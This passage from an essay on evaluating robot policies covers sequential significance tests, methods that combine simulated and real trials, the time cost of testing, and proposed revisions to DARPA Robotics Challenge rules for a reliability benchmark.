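Even with 120 trials, the interval for the gap is almost 30 points wide, and halving its width would take about four times as many trials. But testers can often get an early answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a policy does worse in unfamiliar settings at all.

They cannot simply run an ordinary significance test after every trial and stop when it gives the result they want. Each look is another chance for luck to produce a false alarm, so the total risk rises above the stated 5%. A sequential test allows for repeated looks. One version keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1, and updates it after each round:

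new evidence = old evidence × (1 + 0.5 × (familiar score − unfamiliar score))

A success scores 1 and a failure 0. If the robot succeeds only in the familiar setting, the evidence grows by half. If it succeeds only in the unfamiliar one, the evidence halves. If it succeeds in both or fails in both, the evidence stays the same. Testers conclude there is a gap when the evidence reaches 20. If the policy is really no worse in unfamiliar settings, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often they check.

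Eight rounds in which only the familiar trial succeeds would be enough. With true success rates of 90% and 65%, the test would take roughly 40 rounds on average and might not finish within 60. The formula simplifies N-SCORE, a method from *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) that adjusts the 0.5 as results arrive.

An earlier method, STEP, is more efficient when trials are scored as pass or fail. Testers set a maximum number of trials, and a computer works out in advance which success counts justify stopping at each point. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) used STEP to test a two-armed robot that cleaned up a spill. The robot's policy succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with the kind of towel and mug it had trained on, and in 28% of 50 with a different towel and a taller mug. STEP needed 8 to 13 trials of each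 kind to detect the difference, depending on the maximum chosen.

Small differences take many more trials to detect. In another of their experiments, a policy succeeded 68% of the time in one mix of cluttered and uncluttered scenes and 59% in another, and 100 trials of each were not enough to establish that the success rates differed.

Partial credit can reduce the number of trials further. On five real-robot tasks with a limit of 500 trials, STEP would have used 376 with pass-or-fail scores, while N-SCORE would have used 286 with credit for each completed step. In the valve test, partial credit suits a developer comparing two versions of a policy, but it would be a poor basis for the published result because a robot that always grips the valve and never turns it would get a respectable score.

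Both methods assume that trials are independent and that the mix of settings stays the same, so testers must not leave the hard valves until the last day. A verdict after eight trials also gives little idea of the size of the gap. Testers could stop early to screen out weak robots or compare software versions, but they should complete the planned trials before publishing a rate, unless they use an interval designed for early stopping.

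### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulated trials are cheap but biased, and real ones are accurate but few. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine them with a method called SureSim. Testers draw many settings at random, simulate all of them and run a random few on the real robot as well. The estimate is then

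average of all simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a simulated robot turns 80% of 1,000 unfamiliar valves. In the 60 settings that testers also try with a real robot, the simulated robot succeeds 78% of the time and the real one 65%. The simulator overstates success by 13 percentage points in those settings, so the estimated real success rate across all 1,000 valves is 80 − 13 = 67%.

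This helps only if the simulator predicts which trials will fail. If the simulated and real scores have equal variance and correlation *r*, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − *r*) times the variance of the real scores. The correction is less noisy than the average of the real scores only if *r* is above 0.5.

The published results fit this. Badithela and colleagues tested policies that pick up toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials and at least 700 additional simulated ones. When the correlation was 0.72 or 0.59, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%. The simulations did not help in a third experiment, where the correlation was about −0.05. Simulators model contact poorly, so they could easily fail to help with a stiff valve too. The high correlations that X Square Robot found do not settle this, because they compare whole tasks rather than individual trials.

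SureSim needs a simulated copy of each real setting, which would be laborious to make for a pile of gravel. *X4Val* (2026) describes a way to avoid this one-to-one matching by training a network to predict the real outcomes. But Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, note that the X4Val guarantee holds only for large samples, which robot testers lack.

Chen and Weng use simulator predictions only to decide how to bet against each possible value of the true success rate before each real trial. The trial's outcome increases or reduces the winnings against each value. When the winnings against a value reach 20 times the starting stake, the method rules that value out, and the remaining values form the 95% confidence interval. Inaccurate simulators widen the interval but don't invalidate it, and testers can stop whenever they like. The method assumes that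 the real trials are independent draws from the same mix of settings.

With 30 or fewer real trials, their intervals were on average 32% narrower than those from established methods, and with ten or fewer they were 10% narrower. The experiments included a Unitree G1 humanoid following joystick commands and stored results from a NIST test of a mobile robot arm. The simulators for the stored results were generic probability distributions rather than models of the arm, so some of the gain presumably came from better betting. This approach seems best for the valve test because it does not require trust in a simulator.

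### The cost in days

Krotkov and colleagues realistically estimated that ten or more runs per team would take two weeks. The 46 actual runs took 11.5 hours on four parallel courses. At the same pace, ten runs for each of the 23 teams would have taken 57.5 hours, or ten days.

Ten runs would also have given only a rough estimate of a robot's success rate. *RoboLab* (2026), which describes a simulated benchmark, puts the uncertainty for a robot that succeeds half the time at about 30 percentage points either way after ten trials and about ten points after 100.

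If a valve trial takes five minutes on average, including the change of settings, 120 trials take ten hours. Testing 23 robots on four rigs would then take 57.5 hours, as long as ten full runs, and would measure one task fairly well. Testing all eight tasks this way would take 460 hours, or 80 days at the pace of the Finals. Even if the new methods saved 45% of the trials, which is optimistic, testing would still take 44 days.

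No contest could last that long, so a reliability benchmark should be a permanent facility that tests a few robots at a time. Developers could send software for a shared robot, as in LAGR, and testing could end early for robots that fail half of their first ten trials under familiar conditions. Several copies of the facility would shorten the queue. NIST has already suggested housing its dexterity tests in a shipping container. An annual public contest could still bring the best robots together, but its results would supplement the facility's longer record.

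### Which DRC rules to keep

| Rule at the Finals | Verdict | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks in sequence | Keep, as a later stage | Full runs for robots that have passed the separate tests |
| One-hour clock | Change | A limit for each task; total time published but not used to break ties |
| Better of two runs | Drop | Every run counts |
| Resets | Change | The run has failed at the first touch but continues, to provide data |
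| Blackouts that get shorter | Change | Patterns drawn at random, unrelated to the time elapsed |
| One surprise task a day | Change | A small surprise in many trials |

Full runs through all the tasks reveal problems that testing each task separately misses, but only robots that can already do every task should attempt a full run. A time limit for each task prevents a slow start from using up the time for later tasks. A fire service also cares about total time, and if it has figures for both speed and reliability, it can decide how to weigh them.

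The benchmark can let teams repair and improve their robots between runs without hiding the worse result. A team that changes its robot starts a new series of trials, and the old series stays on the record.

Banning resets, as DARPA first planned, would lose data on the tasks that come after a fall. Testers can help a fallen robot as often as they like and report its later tasks separately, as long as the published success rate counts only runs in which nobody touched the robot.

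Krotkov and colleagues explain that DARPA kept each blackout close to a planned average length to simplify the teams' job, although real blackouts might follow a more complex pattern. Testers could record blackouts in real buildings and replay them in random order, which would show which policies depend on a computer outside the robot.

The unfamiliar trials in the valve test present 60 small surprises instead of DARPA's one large surprise a day. They would not test whether a robot can do an entirely new job, so the full runs should still include such a job, with its result reported separately.

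### Training for the test

Developers will train on the published settings, which exist for that purpose, until scores on them mean nothing. Scores on the held-out settings would also become less informative over time, because each one gives developers a hint about the test. The organisers should therefore limit how often a team can take the test, replace the held-out settings every year and publish the old ones, much as DARPA gave teams its terrain boards after using them.

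The gap would help expose narrow training. If robots improve on last year's valves but do no better on this year's, developers have tuned them to the old test. If success rates on both rise, the robots have probably become better at turning valves. Some of the held-out handles should be custom-made, so that they can't already be in a VLA's training data.

Training for a test does harm mainly when the test covers less than the job requires. A developer who prepares for the benchmark by training a robot on every industrial valve on the market has also built a robot that a plant operator would want.

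### Scoring the robot and its policy apart

Another objection is that a score always measures a robot's body and policy together, as with AgiBot's hook in Beijing. A shared robot removes differences in hardware, but it favours developers whose methods suit that robot. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time on one robot and 60% on another, while a second policy succeeds 75% of the time on both. Which policy is better depends on the robot, so no single number can describe a policy alone.

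For that reason, the benchmark should have one category for software on a shared robot and another for complete systems. In the shared category, testers should run every policy on at least two copies of the robot, since supposedly identical set-ups in Learning Locomotion could behave differently. They could also compare parts of the software. In LAGR, NIST built a controller into which teams could plug their own algorithms, so a tester can swap one module and leave the rest unchanged. This is harder with a VLA, because a single network performs most of the functions.

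A developer needs these comparisons to decide what to fix. A fire service buys the robot and its policy together, so the combined success rate is the right measure for it, as long as the robot it receives has the same hand and software as the one tested.
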